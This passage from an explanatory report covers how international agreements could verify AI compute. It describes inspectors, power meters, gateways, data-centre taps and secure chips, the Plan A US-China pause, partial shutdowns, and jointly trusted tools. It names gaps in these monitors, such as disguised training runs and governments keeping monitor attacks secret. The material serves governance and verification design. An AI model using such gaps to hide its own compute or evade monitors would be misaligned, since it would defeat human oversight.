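Inspectors can start before any of the new equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could immediately count chips and set up cameras to check that none leave, provided governments let them into the data centres. The first and last times in the next table are based on Scher and Thiergart's estimates. The others are rough judgments based on the published figures and the maturity of each tool.

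| What arrives | When | What an agreement could then check | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, chip counts, cameras and interviews | At once | That declared chips exist and stay in place, and that switched-off halls stay off | What running chips compute |
| Power meters on racks and buildings | Within months | That no large training run is under way on chips reserved for inference | Small or well-disguised runs |
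| Gateways and a trusted cluster | 1 to 2 years | That users' replies come from tested models | Secret work that sends out very little |
| Taps inside the data centre | 1 to 3 years | Which models and data the chips loaded, and whether training ran as declared | Traffic that stays within a rack |
| New chips with security features | 2 to 5 years | The work of each chip, job by job | Older chips, and distrust of the manufacturer |

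A reply under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* on the forum LessWrong recommends starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. Cankaya would likewise install the gateway first, because it provides the most security for the money, then the taps on storage links, which show when chips load a model or save a checkpoint. Taps between accelerators would come last.

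A ban on all large training runs is easier to verify early on than a cap, because the verifier only has to find out whether training is happening. To enforce the cap of 10²⁶ operations, the verifier must also measure how much training took place and link successive runs. The first agreement that governments could verify might therefore be stricter than the one they would prefer, though they could relax it as better tools arrived.

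Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. According to hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries would first declare their computing infrastructure. They would then pause all new training runs, probably using checks that chips were doing only inference, and resume training after long negotiations. Another summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), estimates that developing the verification technology would take one to two years, which is within the range of the other estimates.

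In Plan A's scenario, companies resume scaling up their models in January 2030. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) explains that this date is not essential to the plan and assumes that both sides have quickly become confident in their protection against the theft of model weights. If they were clearly not confident, they could stay paused, so finishing the taps and meters would not be enough to end the pause.

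### A pause before the tools are ready

If a crisis pushed governments into a pause next month, they would have inspectors and cameras but few trustworthy meters and no gateways. Inspectors can see that a hall has no power, but not whether a running accelerator is training a model or answering a user. An early pause that rivals could verify might therefore mean switching off data centres, or at least every hall where nobody could yet check what the accelerators were doing.

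A year without power would cost the example developer about $14 billion in revenue if all its accelerators were selling tokens at the rate in Cankaya's example. Customers would also lose services unrelated to the danger. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is meant to avoid this by halting dangerous development while keeping current, safe applications available under close inspection.

Governments could also switch off only part of the fleet. Larsen's best guess is that cutting the computing used for AI research to a tenth would slow a period of self-accelerating AI progress by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. If the example developer kept 10,000 accelerators running for its customers and secretly used them all for training, it would need about 290 days to reach the cap instead of 29. A partial shutdown would therefore leave much more time to install equipment,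 even if inspectors learned nothing about what the remaining chips were doing.

Larsen cites an objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls the extra computing power that Plan A would hold back from AI research "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down. A data centre that is only switched off poses the same risk. Removing parts and storing them under joint guard would slow a restart after a breakdown, but it would also make a legitimate restart slower and more expensive.

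IFP fears that if governments do not prepare, public pressure after an accident could lead to hasty measures, and it cites a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. It recommends preparations that would be useful even if the feared risks never materialised. Some verification equipment fits that description because it also helps protect a developer's weights against theft.

### Developing tools that rivals could both trust

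IFP proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, form a consortium with industry to prototype and deploy verification tools. The consortium would organise shared testbeds, prize competitions funded by philanthropists and the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. The US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation would run separate research programmes. IFP also wants CAISI to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, which is slightly less than the lowest estimate above for equipping one developer.

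A device certified by an American consortium would not automatically satisfy China. IFP recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, and having countries with national AI institutes collaborate on the technical work. But it also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a verification programme from the same source had the same aim. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the dialogue formally began, warned that competition over chips, talent and military uses would make any talks on AI safety vulnerable to disputes about access and verification.

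Twelve Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026). The paper draws on past cooperation between countries and considers how to turn broad goals into checkable claims. It divides verification methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how to advance research that both countries would trust. The researchers caution that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements will require more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

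The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Amodo also cites, is a precedent from nuclear arms control. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, so both could compare methods on the same events. An AI version could use older accelerators and an openly available model, so engineers from both countries could run the same tests without exposing anything valuable. Each side could secretly insert false records to see whether the other found them.

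The two countries don't have to agree on a single trusted supplier. In Cankaya's design, each country provides its own computers for repeating the work, and the two sets of results are compared. Simple devices could also come from a jointly supervised factory using older chip technology, which Harack and colleagues consider more practical than jointly producing the most advanced chips. Publishing the designs would let each country build its own copies and take apart a few of the other's.

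A government that discovers during joint testing how to defeat a monitor may keep the attack secret for later use, a weakness that the nuclear precedent does not fully address. Public rewards for finding flaws, which Harack and colleagues recommend, would encourage independent researchers to report them but could not make an intelligence agency do so. Using different devices from different suppliers would offer some protection, because a government with one secret attack would still have to defeat the other devices at the same time.
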